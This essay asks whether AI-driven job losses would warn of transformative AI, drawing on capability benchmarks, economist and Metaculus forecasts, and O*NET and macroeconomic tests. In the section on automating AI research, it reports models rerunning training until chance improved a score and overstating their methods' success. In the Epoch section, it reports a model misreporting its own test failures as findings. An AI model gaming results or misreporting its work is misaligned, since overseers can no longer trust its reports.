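Recent advances in mathematics are an example of AI progress without job losses. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and in November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. Carbonaro reports that US unemployment was 4.0% that month, down from 4.5% a year earlier. However, very few people prove theorems for a living, and a computer can check a proof. These advances are good evidence that AI can do extraordinary intellectual work without affecting the job figures. They are weaker evidence that employers are slow to adopt AI, because the results don't show whether AI can do the work most people are paid for.

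### Research inside AI companies

AI could also become transformative before most employers have changed anything if it speeds up AI research. A few companies could then build much better systems while everyone else was still learning to use the old ones.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most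 informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Anthropic's rules set the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at roughly twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and argues that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

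This would hardly show up in employment data. The Current Population Survey (CPS) samples roughly one household in 2,200, so if AI did the work of 10,000 researchers at these companies, the survey would include only four or five of them. The companies might also keep all 10,000 and have them direct more AI systems.

There is also evidence that AI is still far from doing research by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Anthropic's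 Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the methods' success and originality.

Newer models did better, probably because their training data included the published method, but they still did not match it. This is one test of one kind of discovery, and its findings are compatible with METR's. Even if AI can't yet do a whole project alone, it can make researchers much faster by writing their code and running their experiments. A laboratory could therefore speed up a great deal without replacing its researchers.

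### Why job losses may come early

The argument that job losses would come before transformative AI starts from the weaknesses of AI tests. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, illustrates them. METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take people two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

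METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why a time horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI could automate a working day. METR times people who know little about the project, so they are closer to new recruits than to experienced employees. Most tasks have clear instructions and a result that software can check, whereas most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that are hard to measure. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

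Paid work tests these missing abilities. An employer that replaces its billing staff with AI loses money if the AI handles 90% of queries well but gives the other customers wrong refunds. If the employer doesn't bring the staff back and customers don't complain, the AI has shown reliability that benchmarks can't easily measure.

Epoch AI's tests on its own work suggest how large the difference is. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a finding about what the models could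 do. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work the models produced. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that two newer models and four others also fell short of the standard for employees.

Epoch had removed one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An occupation could lose jobs in the same way, as AI reached an acceptable standard in one task after another. Jobs made up mostly of tasks that are easy for AI would disappear first, while AI was still failing at planning and judgment. Those losses would be a leading indicator of transformative AI, because they would come before AI could do most work.

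There may be a similar gap in AI companies' own research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that benchmarks predict AI will complete 80% of the time with the length OpenAI and Google observe internally. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the difference may come from Naam's method, which converted scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's measure. Even a much smaller gap would mean that benchmarks considerably overstate how much useful work AI can do.

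By these arguments, job losses are more convincing evidence than a benchmark score, but they also come later. An AI system would first do well on the benchmark, then prove useful at work, and only then affect employment. Job losses can therefore give early warning only of abilities that AI does not yet have.

### How gradually AI improves

How much warning job losses would give depends on whether AI gets better at work gradually or in jumps. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 41 language models answer about 12,000 examples of tasks from O\*NET. People with experience of each kind of work rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without changes.

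The researchers found that AI progress was a "rising tide", with newer models doing somewhat better on short and long tasks alike. In "crashing waves", models would go from nearly always failing at a kind of task to nearly always succeeding within a short time. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models produced acceptable answers to 60% of tasks that take people about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they did so for more than 70%.

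The two patterns differ in how much AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In the worker-rated study, it fell from 60% to about 53% when tasks were ten times as long. The researchers estimate that in METR's data it would fall from 60% to about 34%. At the recent pace of progress, AI would take a little under three years to go from 20% to 80% success on a given METR task, and nearly eight years on a typical task in the worker-rated study. The worker-rated pattern therefore leaves employers much more time to start replacing people before AI becomes reliable.

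Mertens and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the kind of task. METR's software problems usually have a definite answer, while the worker-rated tasks cover many fields and allow many good answers. Their study probably also overstates how ready AI is for work, because each question contained all the information the model needed and answers could not exceed 700 words. A real employee has to find out what the client wants and which files matter.

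If progress continues at the same pace, the researchers project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, and near-perfect success rates at average quality by 2035. They describe this as a fast scenario, since growth in computing power may slow. If employers began replacing people at the 2030 level and moved as slowly as the film-processing industry did, they would cut about half of the affected jobs by 2035, which would be a visible warning. With faster AI progress or slower employers, most of the cuts would come after AI reached the level projected for 2035.

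The worker ratings also help explain which jobs have been lost so far. The table compares each group's success rate in the study with Dominski and colleagues' estimate of its share of the fall in under-30s' employment in the CPS. It leaves out occupations that mostly involve physical work or care, because the study tested only their written tasks.

| Occupational group | Acceptable answers from AI | Share of the fall among under-30s |
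|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 64% | 42% |
| Sales | 63% | None |
| Arts and media | 57% | 11% |
| Management | 56% | None |
| Computer and mathematical | 56% | 2% |
| Business, financial, architecture and engineering | 55–56% | 7% |
| Legal | 50% | None |

Office work accounts for the largest share of the fall in employment, and AI did best at it. AI did worst at legal work, where young people's employment has held up. Based on exposure scores alone, computing jobs should have suffered most. AI may have scored lower on computing tasks partly because they are longer, taking people an average of 20 hours compared with three for office tasks. Sales does not fit the pattern, and seven groups are too few to prove anything. But the comparison suggests that employers have cut jobs where AI's work is already acceptable, which would have to happen for job losses to come before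 transformative AI.

### Cuts made in expectation of AI

Job losses can also come before AI is able to do the work. A company may stop hiring analysts because its managers expect AI to do the job next year, or because investors expect managers to say it will. If the AI then falls short, the company has to hire again, and anyone who treated the hiring freeze as evidence of AI's ability would have been wrong.

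Even when the managers turn out to be right, their decision to cut jobs adds little information, because they probably formed their expectations from the same product launches and benchmark results that forecasters follow. Forecasters who treat the cuts as separate evidence would be counting the same news twice.

It is unclear how common such cuts are. Molgaard doubts that AI directly caused most of the job losses that employers have blamed on it, such as those at technology companies. But in the experiment that Frank and colleagues describe, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities did not change their hiring plans. They may act differently later, particularly if competitors announce cuts first.

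Workers can act on expectations too. Metaculus forecasters expect fewer Americans to earn four-year degrees by 2035, partly because students doubt that a degree in a field AI might automate will lead to a job. If this doubt keeps students out of accounting, the number of young accountants will fall whether or not AI learns to do the work.

Companies that hire less because they expect AI to do the work should resume hiring if the technology disappoints, and their remaining staff should be overworked in the meantime. If AI is already doing the work, companies should be able to produce as much as before with fewer people. Telling these cases apart requires data on output as well as on employment by occupation.

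### Comparing job data with tests of AI

Results on direct tests of AI have changed much sooner and faster than employment. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long the tasks it can complete take people. It found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recently about every four. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to the measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

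At that rate, time horizons grew roughly seven- or eightfold between July 2025 and June 2026. Over the same eleven months, the shortfall of young workers in AI-exposed jobs, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure in payroll records, rose from 15% to 19%. Someone watching only the job figures would have seen a modest change during one of the fastest periods of AI progress.

The exact time horizons are much less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling uncertainty in people's completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible error in those times could move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than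 tasks taking two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Tests also become less precise as AI approaches the hardest tasks in them. METR's earlier set of tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. When METR (2026) expanded the set, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of five to 66 hours.

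Adding harder tasks solves this only for a while, and the results are more difficult to score. In METR's newest tests, models designed evaluations of AI, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These tests are closer to ordinary professional work, but they depend on expert opinion and cover only a few tasks.

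Job data are nearly useless while AI affects few workers, but they become more precise as losses grow. Capability tests are therefore the better early signal, and occupational losses are a later check on whether high scores translate into work that employers will pay for. Tests can also cover a new model within weeks of its release. Payroll and household data take about as long to appear, but they reflect decisions that employers may have made a year or more earlier.

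### What economists expect

Most forecasters expect the main job losses to come after AI has become much more capable. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports the results of a Forecasting Research Institute survey on this question, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy, 38 forecasters with unusually good records, and about 400 members of the public.

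The survey described three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them, and surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. This is close to Karnofsky's standard of AI that could do most paid work at a competitive price. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the "moderate" scenario 47% and the "slow" scenario 39%.

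The table shows the median economist's forecasts for the United States in the two extreme scenarios. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | Slow, 2030 | Rapid, 2030 | Slow, 2050 | Rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 61.5% | 59.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
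| Unemployment, ages 20 to 24 | 9% | 11% | 8.2% | 10% |
| Workers' share of output | 55% | 52% | 52% | 45% |

Economists expect unemployment of only 6% in a year when AI could do nearly all clerical and customer service work. The gap in labor force participation between the slow and rapid scenarios is 2.2 percentage points in 2030 and 4.2 in 2050, so about half of the effect comes after 2030. Some of this later effect may come from further AI progress instead of slow adoption, since the scenarios only describe AI up to 2030. The researchers estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

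Economists who expected AI to have modest effects on growth most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, whose effects on productivity took decades to appear. Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of what capable AI would do to it, and less from different views of how fast AI will improve. Cunningham, a researcher at METR, had argued the reverse. If Karger and colleagues are right, a forecaster who is convinced that AI will soon surpass people at most tasks might still expect few early job losses.

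The survey also asked each respondent to rank ten of 43 broad occupational groups by how much their employment would change between 2025 and 2030. Economists most often expected growth in personal services, personal care, health professions and the armed forces. They most often expected decline among keyboard clerks, other clerical workers, machine operators and assemblers. The jobs expected to decline are mostly ones that computers and robots were already removing.

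The ranking hardly changed when economists assumed rapid AI progress. For most groups, fewer of them expected growth, but the differences were not statistically significant, and each occupation had few ratings. The ranking was also unrelated to the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. If economists are right, occupations would shrink in much the same order before 2030 whether AI progress was slow or rapid, so the size of the losses would be more informative than the order.

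Economists expected office jobs to do fairly well. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share of the labour force in business and analytical work to stay at 20% to 21% up to 2050, while skilled trades and industrial work fell from about 13% to 8%. The experienced forecasters expected the white-collar share to fall to 16%, and the people who work on AI expected it to fall to 18%. So a large fall in office employment would surprise most economists more than it would surprise people who work on AI.

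### What Metaculus, the government and Amodei expect

Metaculus forecasters are more pessimistic about office work. Their median forecasts put American employment 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3% over a decade, which Metaculus treats as a rough baseline for employment if AI has little effect. If that growth came evenly, the Metaculus forecast would be about 2% below the bureau's path in 2030 and 7% below it in 2035, so more than two-thirds of the shortfall would appear after 2030.

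The forecasters expect large declines by 2035 for software developers, lawyers, financial specialists and sales representatives. They also expect robots to displace warehouse workers, who are fairly safe according to exposure scores. When Metaculus launched the hub, the median forecast was that the most vulnerable occupations would shrink by 17.2% by 2035 and the least vulnerable would grow by 4.6%, with nurses and restaurant servers among those growing. The hub calls an occupation vulnerable if its forecast is among the worst, so these two figures are not evidence that exposure scores predict job losses. Forecasters initially expected the number of schoolteachers to grow, but now expect a mild decline.

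Forecasters expect the clearest effects among young graduates, whose unemployment rate would double from about 6% to 12% by 2035. People may also keep their jobs while doing less work, which forecasters call "dark leisure". This would delay the signal, since employment counts would still include them.

Medians hide a lot of disagreement. One professional forecaster, Ľuboš Saloky, expects employment to fall by about 11% by 2035. The questions also cover changes in employment from any cause, so a recession or lower immigration could produce a fall too. Metaculus has asked forecasters what they would expect if AI stopped improving, which should help to separate AI's effect from other causes.

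US government forecasts show almost no sign of a shock. The Congressional Budget Office expects unemployment of 4.5% and an average gain of 31,000 jobs a month in 2027, according to Carbonaro. It also expects labour force participation to average 62.1% in the late 2040s, about four points above the median economist's forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects only slightly slower growth for the occupations in which people use Claude most.

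Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of early losses. He told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. On that timeline, the losses would arrive at about the same time as the AI that Amodei expects, or shortly after it, and well before 2035.

So far, employment is falling much more slowly than that. In the payroll records, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, or 3% a year. This group only roughly matches entry-level white-collar workers. To reach half its 2022 size by May 2030, it would have to shrink by about 14% a year from now on, slightly faster than film processing did after most people had switched to digital cameras.

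## What pattern of job losses would be a real departure?

Occupations collapse fairly often in an otherwise normal economy. Sampson's *Predicting Job Automation* quotes official figures showing that between 2001 and 2017 the United States lost 90% of its telephone operators, 61% of its telemarketers and 45% of its travel agents. A real departure would be a pattern of losses that earlier automation, business cycles and policy rarely produce. Researchers have devised tests for similar breaks with the past in occupations and in whole economies.

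### Are machines taking over different kinds of jobs?

The closest precedent is *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, by Scholl and Hanson (2019). They reasoned that a new kind of machine should change which jobs become automated, how automated they become, or both. They collected 1,505 O\*NET ratings of how automated jobs are, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"), for 832 types of American job between 1999 and 2019. They then identified job features that predicted these ratings and checked whether the same features did so throughout the period.

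Pay, employment and two published scores of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation in the ratings. The best 25 of O\*NET's other job features explained about 55%, and adding pay, employment and the scores hardly improved on that. The strongest feature was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. Another of the 25 was the importance of repeating the same tasks. Both fit assembly-line or data-entry work much better than anything specific to AI.

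Neither the features that best predicted automation nor the average automation rating changed over the 20 years. The main change was that jobs gained more of the features associated with automation, enough to predict a rise of about a third of a standard deviation in the rating. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that a task may become easier to automate once machines do the tasks next to it.

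On average, jobs that became more automated did not gain or lose pay or employment. Scholl and Hanson inferred that workers have little to fear even if an automation revolution comes. That goes further than their evidence, because the automation ratings they used reflect older kinds of machines, and a revolution would involve a different kind.

The ratings are also a flawed measure. O\*NET now gets them from people who do the job, and their idea of automation may change over time. Scholl and Hanson acknowledge that if it did, automation could have increased greatly while the ratings stayed the same. Sampson gives the example of a word processor, which an office worker might once have counted as automation but now takes for granted. Sampson also compared the 2011 and 2023 ratings of 397 jobs that O\*NET had recently updated, and found that 243 had fallen and 151 had risen, though most American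 jobs probably did not become less automated in those years.

The fall may also have happened because the most automated jobs have disappeared. The ratings come from questionnaires that workers fill in, so they miss automation that replaces a worker completely, as when a travel website replaces a travel agent. That kind of automation matters most for job losses.

Sampson found that jobs with low ratings in 2011 tended to rise and jobs with high ratings tended to fall, and suggested that AI may be moving into skilled work. Chance is a simpler explanation for at least part of this pattern. Each 2011 rating averages the answers of about 32 people, so a job that got unusually high answers by chance that year would usually be rated closer to average the next time. Any estimate of AI's effect on these ratings has to account for this first.

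Hanson added in May 2025 that five more years of data had not changed the results much. This is weak evidence about generative AI, because O\*NET updates only about 100 jobs a year, so at most about 200 of the new ratings could date from after ChatGPT's release. By now there should be about 400. Researchers could fit the 25-feature formula to the ratings from 1999 to 2019, use it to predict the ratings since 2022, and see where its predictions are wrong. If it predicts as well as before, AI is probably automating the same kinds of jobs as earlier machines. If it underestimates automation in jobs that involve writing, analysis or advice, the kind of automation has changed. To correct for changing rating standards, O\*NET could ask each new group of workers to rate the same fictional job as well as their own.

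To test job losses directly, researchers would have to predict changes in employment instead of ratings, which is harder. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) found that how automated or repetitive an occupation was in 2005 was only weakly related to how its employment changed over the next ten years. If the old formula predicts poorly, a change in it is hard to detect.

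Researchers' views of which jobs machines could do have already changed. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares exposure scores with a survey of workers in 505 occupations. The jobs that Frey and Osborne considered easiest to automate in 2013 tended to be those that workers found less satisfying and meaningful. That relationship is absent from the 2023 scores by Eloundou and colleagues. These scores measure what AI could do, so they don't show that people in satisfying jobs are losing work.

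Governments may eventually run tests like these themselves. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls on the main US statistical agencies to study AI's effect on the labour market, and two bills in Congress would bring the work together in one research hub.

### Tests for a whole economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) tested whether AI is about to make economic growth accelerate without limit. He dates the singularity from when the economy grows by more than 20% a year.

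In Nordhaus's model, an economy produces goods with labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software that keep improving. If firms can easily replace workers with machines, they use more and more machines, which help to make further machines, so growth speeds up. The acceleration can take a long time to become visible. In a simulation where the number of workers stays fixed and machines improve by 10% a year, growth takes off only after about 70 years.

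Nordhaus derived six signs of such an economy and looked for them in American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a successor to his tests, which keeps three of the six signs and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation (*Tracking the economic singularity*, 2026).

| Nordhaus's test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
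| Machines can easily replace workers | Ambiguous | Dropped, because estimates are hard to keep consistent |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | Negative | No sign of a break |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but about a century from the singularity | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Negative | Dropped, because theory allows either direction |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Positive, but more than a century from the singularity | Mild evidence on two measures, strong on a third |
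| Official statistics are missing productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now, because nobody publishes regular estimates |

The dates come from extending past trends. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when owners of capital receive about 80% of all income. Their share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, which would take it to 80% around 2100. This method can't give warning of a sudden change because it assumes the trend will continue. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter also objects that Nordhaus uses fairly little data, all of it short-term, and a model that makes strong assumptions about what technological change would look like.

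The Stanford tracker instead tests whether each measure is unusually high. The researchers simulate the range of values they would expect for each measure if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A reading in the top fifth of that range counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one in the top twentieth as strong evidence. In July 2026, two of the twelve measures showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, but the researchers saw nothing decisive.

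Six out of twelve reached the top fifth, more than the two or three expected by chance, but both strong readings, for capital's share of income and for software and research, continue trends that began long before generative AI. The tracker counts a trend that persists after 2010 as evidence, so a strong reading doesn't necessarily mean that anything has changed since ChatGPT.

All these measures are national totals, so they should change only after AI has spread widely. The researchers say they chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators. The mix of job losses might change sooner, but there is less theory about what it should look like. In Nordhaus's simulation, workers' share of income falls towards zero, yet their pay grows at an accelerating rate, reaching 200% a year by year 80. So an AI transformation need not lower wages, although other models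 predict that it would.

### How large an ordinary wave can be

The size of job losses is a poor test of whether they depart from past patterns. In 1880, 41% of American workers were in agriculture, and Deming and colleagues describe the move out of farming by 1960 as one of the two large shifts in the job mix since 1880. Even if all of those workers had left farming, about half a percentage point of the workforce would have moved each year. Office and administrative jobs employ about 13% of young American workers today. If the share is similar at other ages and AI halves it within ten years, about 0.65 points of the workforce would have to move each year. That would be faster than the decline of farming and very hard on the people affected, but it would also continue a decline in office work that began in the 1970s.

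The loss of a highly skilled job would not be a real departure either. In the nineteenth century, people called "lightning calculators", who could add several columns of figures at once, were in great demand. Mechanical calculators then made the skill worthless, and the economy carried on much as before.

The table lists seven patterns that would be more informative. No study has tested the proposed thresholds, and an ordinary wave of automation could meet some of them.

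| Pattern | Data to watch | Proposed threshold | Commonest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical and interpersonal jobs shrink | Annual wage survey, with O\*NET task ratings | Such occupations with 9% of all jobs shrink by 8% or more in three years | Weak hiring of graduates |
| Experienced workers lose jobs too | Payroll records by age; CPS | Employment at 35 to 49 falls at least half as fast as at 22 to 25 | Earlier hiring cuts reaching older ages |
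| Occupations with unlike tasks shrink together | Annual wage survey, with O\*NET task ratings | Routine and non-routine jobs, both mental and manual, all shrink at once | A recession |
| Other occupations stop taking in displaced workers | CPS; Census records of new firms | No growth relative to the adult population for three years | New jobs that arrive late, at new firms |
| Employment and pay fall while output rises | National accounts; pay of people who stay in work | Both fall for two years while total output grows at its usual rate or faster | Slower immigration |
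| Losses follow advances in AI | Monthly payroll records; dated tests of AI | Losses begin in the predicted order in at least five occupations | Choosing the dates after seeing the data |
| Losses last, and appear in other countries | CPS; Nordic registers; European labour survey | Three years without a recession, in at least three countries | A shock that several countries share |

### Which jobs and which workers

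Computers mostly increased demand for people who analyse, persuade and manage, so a lasting fall in these jobs would reverse a pattern about fifty years old. Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, found that automation of low-wage work sped up after the financial crisis and reduced both mental and manual routine jobs, while demand rose for low-wage jobs that involve dealing with people.

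A real departure would be a decline of about 8% or more in three years in analytical and interpersonal occupations that together hold at least 9% of American jobs. This threshold comes from Handel's figures for 1999 to 2018. Occupations that shrank at that rate, which is equivalent to at least a quarter per decade, held 9% of American jobs at the start of that period. Human resources workers and management analysts now show some decline, but mainly among the young.

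The threshold counts workers of all ages because one based only on young people's jobs could have given a false alarm about skilled office work more than ten years before ChatGPT. Marginal Revolution's *The Declining Fortunes of the Young Since 2000* (2014) quotes Beaudry, Green and Sand's finding that almost every new group of workers after 2000 was less likely than the one before to start out in a cognitive occupation. For the group that started in 2010, the share starting in these occupations was back to about its 1990 level.

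It would also be new if experienced workers lost their jobs nearly as fast as hiring of beginners fell. In the past, employers mostly shrank an occupation by hiring fewer people, though experienced workers suffered in other ways. Autor and Dorn found that between 1980 and 2005 older graduates increasingly worked in lower-paid, less skilled jobs, while the new well-paid jobs went almost entirely to young graduates. If employment fell quickly among people in their forties throughout the exposed occupations, that would suggest AI can replace judgment that takes years to learn. So far their employment in these occupations has grown.

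This test will become less reliable after about 2032. People whom employers did not hire at 25 in 2022 will be missing from the count of 35-year-old workers in 2032, even if employers dismiss no experienced workers. Researchers can avoid this error by following the same people over time and checking whether more of them are leaving exposed occupations than before.

The threshold requires losses in very different occupations at once, including non-routine physical work such as cleaning and truck driving, which earlier computers hardly affected. Losses this broad would suggest that AI has become general. Without the physical work, they could come from a single technology that handles text well. Mertens and colleagues expect AI to improve across a wide range of text-based tasks, so translators, paralegals and market analysts, whose jobs consist largely of reading and writing, could all lose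 work in the same few years.

Simultaneous job losses in very different occupations would be a strong signal of transformative AI only if the economy were growing. A recession also cuts construction, restaurant and office jobs together, but total output falls too, and many of the jobs return afterwards. Even in a growing economy, two separate technologies could be responsible. Online shopping reduced retail sales jobs in the 2010s while office software was reducing clerical ones, and cheap robots could similarly arrive alongside better language models.

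### Where displaced workers go and what they earn

Earlier automation moved people into other occupations. Autor and Dorn found that between 1980 and 2005, growth in low-paid jobs made up for almost all the middle-paid jobs lost by workers without a degree. For graduates, growth in higher-paid and lower-paid jobs made up for the losses in roughly equal parts. If health care, personal services, transport and professional work all stopped growing while clerical jobs disappeared, displaced workers would have no obvious occupations to move into.

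Low-paid service jobs, one of these routes, had already stopped growing before generative AI, as Deming and colleagues found. A test based only on cleaners and waiters would therefore have indicated a departure too early. The threshold should cover all the growing occupations together, and several of them, including health care, are still adding jobs.

New work may also appear later than the losses, and in different firms. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses Census data on firms' ages to study the spread of computers. New firms accounted for all net job growth while existing firms shrank overall, and the new firms' share of payroll eventually reached two-fifths. In the industries most exposed to automation, existing firms fell behind from the early 1980s, and new ones pulled ahead only later.

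Researchers could therefore mistake the first years of an ordinary wave for a departure, especially if they use the ADP panel, which leaves out new firms. The same paper finds no relationship between AI exposure and job creation or loss, at new or existing workplaces, up to early 2026. Its model predicts this result at the current rate of adoption, but we would also expect it if AI had no effect on jobs. Other studies it cites report 10% to 20% more new businesses in industries where AI can help with the tasks of founding a company. If these businesses later hire people, displaced workers could find jobs there.

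Pay helps to show whether workers have other jobs to move to. In the occupations Autor and Thompson studied, automation tended to push employment and pay in opposite directions, so a fall in both across many occupations would be unusual. If both fell across the whole economy while output rose, it would mean that firms could produce more with fewer people and did not need to raise pay to keep them. Average pay can hide a fall because it rises when employers have fewer young, low-paid staff, so the test should use the pay of people who stay in work.

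Slower immigration can also produce part of this pattern. Suppose nine workers each produce goods worth $100 a day and a tenth produces $50. If the tenth leaves the country, output per worker rises from $95 to $100, but total output falls from $950 to $900. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist* in *The Nightly*, suggests that something similar happened in the United States when tighter immigration policy removed workers from farming and construction. The threshold therefore uses total output rather than output per worker. An economy recovering from a recession can also grow for a year or two without adding jobs, so the threshold's two-year period should not start right after a recession.

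Economists disagree on whether AI is already raising output. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (aleximas 2026), a post on an economist's blog, argues that official data revised upwards early in 2026 show signs of gains from AI. The Stanford tracker found no break in productivity growth in July 2026. The disagreement could be about timing, because a gain must be large or last several years to stand out from normal variation.

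### Timing and persistence

If AI causes the losses, they should begin after it becomes able to do the work. AT&T introduced mechanical switches in different cities at different times, so researchers could compare those cities. But AI models reach the whole country at once, and companies release major ones every few months, so almost any fall in employment begins soon after a release. Other economic changes can also coincide with a release, as when interest rates rose in the year ChatGPT appeared.

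A better test would cover several occupations, and researchers would make their predictions in advance. They could record when AI first does each occupation's main tasks to a standard that employers accept, and predict that job losses will begin in the same order. Five occupations have 120 possible orders, so chance would produce the right one less than 1% of the time. Employers in some fields adopt AI more slowly than in others, so a real effect might not follow the order exactly. The recent acceleration in young people's job losses, as AI agents spread through workplaces, provides only one date, which is not enough to test an order.

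The losses should also continue outside recessions. American firms made most of their past cuts to routine jobs in recessions, so a steady fall during several years of growth would be unusual. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI has already been falling for more than three years without a recession.

Losses in several countries would help to rule out local causes, such as the American tax rule on software research. Brookings also lists tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as possible causes, and comparing countries helps to separate their effects from AI's because tariffs and immigration rules differ. Such comparisons help less with over-hiring and remote work, because the pandemic affected many countries at once. The best comparison would include countries whose interest rates and labour laws differ. The evidence so far from Denmark and the rest of Europe is mixed.

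Even losses that last for years in many countries could be ordinary. Middle-paid jobs fell as a share of employment in all 16 European countries that Goos and colleagues studied over 13 years. Office automation could cause similarly long and widespread losses, follow improvements in AI closely and reduce clerical workers' pay. It would be much less likely to reduce analytical and physical jobs at the same time, or to stop the rest of the economy from creating jobs.

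A cautious rule would therefore call the losses a real departure only if analytical, interpersonal and physical jobs all shrank, other occupations stopped taking in the displaced workers, and both trends continued for three years without a recession. Evidence on age, pay, output and timing would help show whether AI was the cause. This rule could take three years to confirm a change that people in the affected jobs had noticed in the first year.

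### Weak and strong signals

A likelihood ratio shows how much a pattern should change someone's mind about a hypothesis. It is the probability of the pattern if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years.

The weak pattern might be a fall in the hiring of young people for clerical work. Its probability is 0.8 if transformative AI is coming and 0.5 if it is not, because hiring slumps and ordinary software often cause it too. The strict pattern, which would be the real departure, is losses in very different jobs, with no other work for the workers to move into. Its probability is 0.03 if transformative AI is not coming and only 0.3 if it is, because AI might transform science before it affects most jobs.

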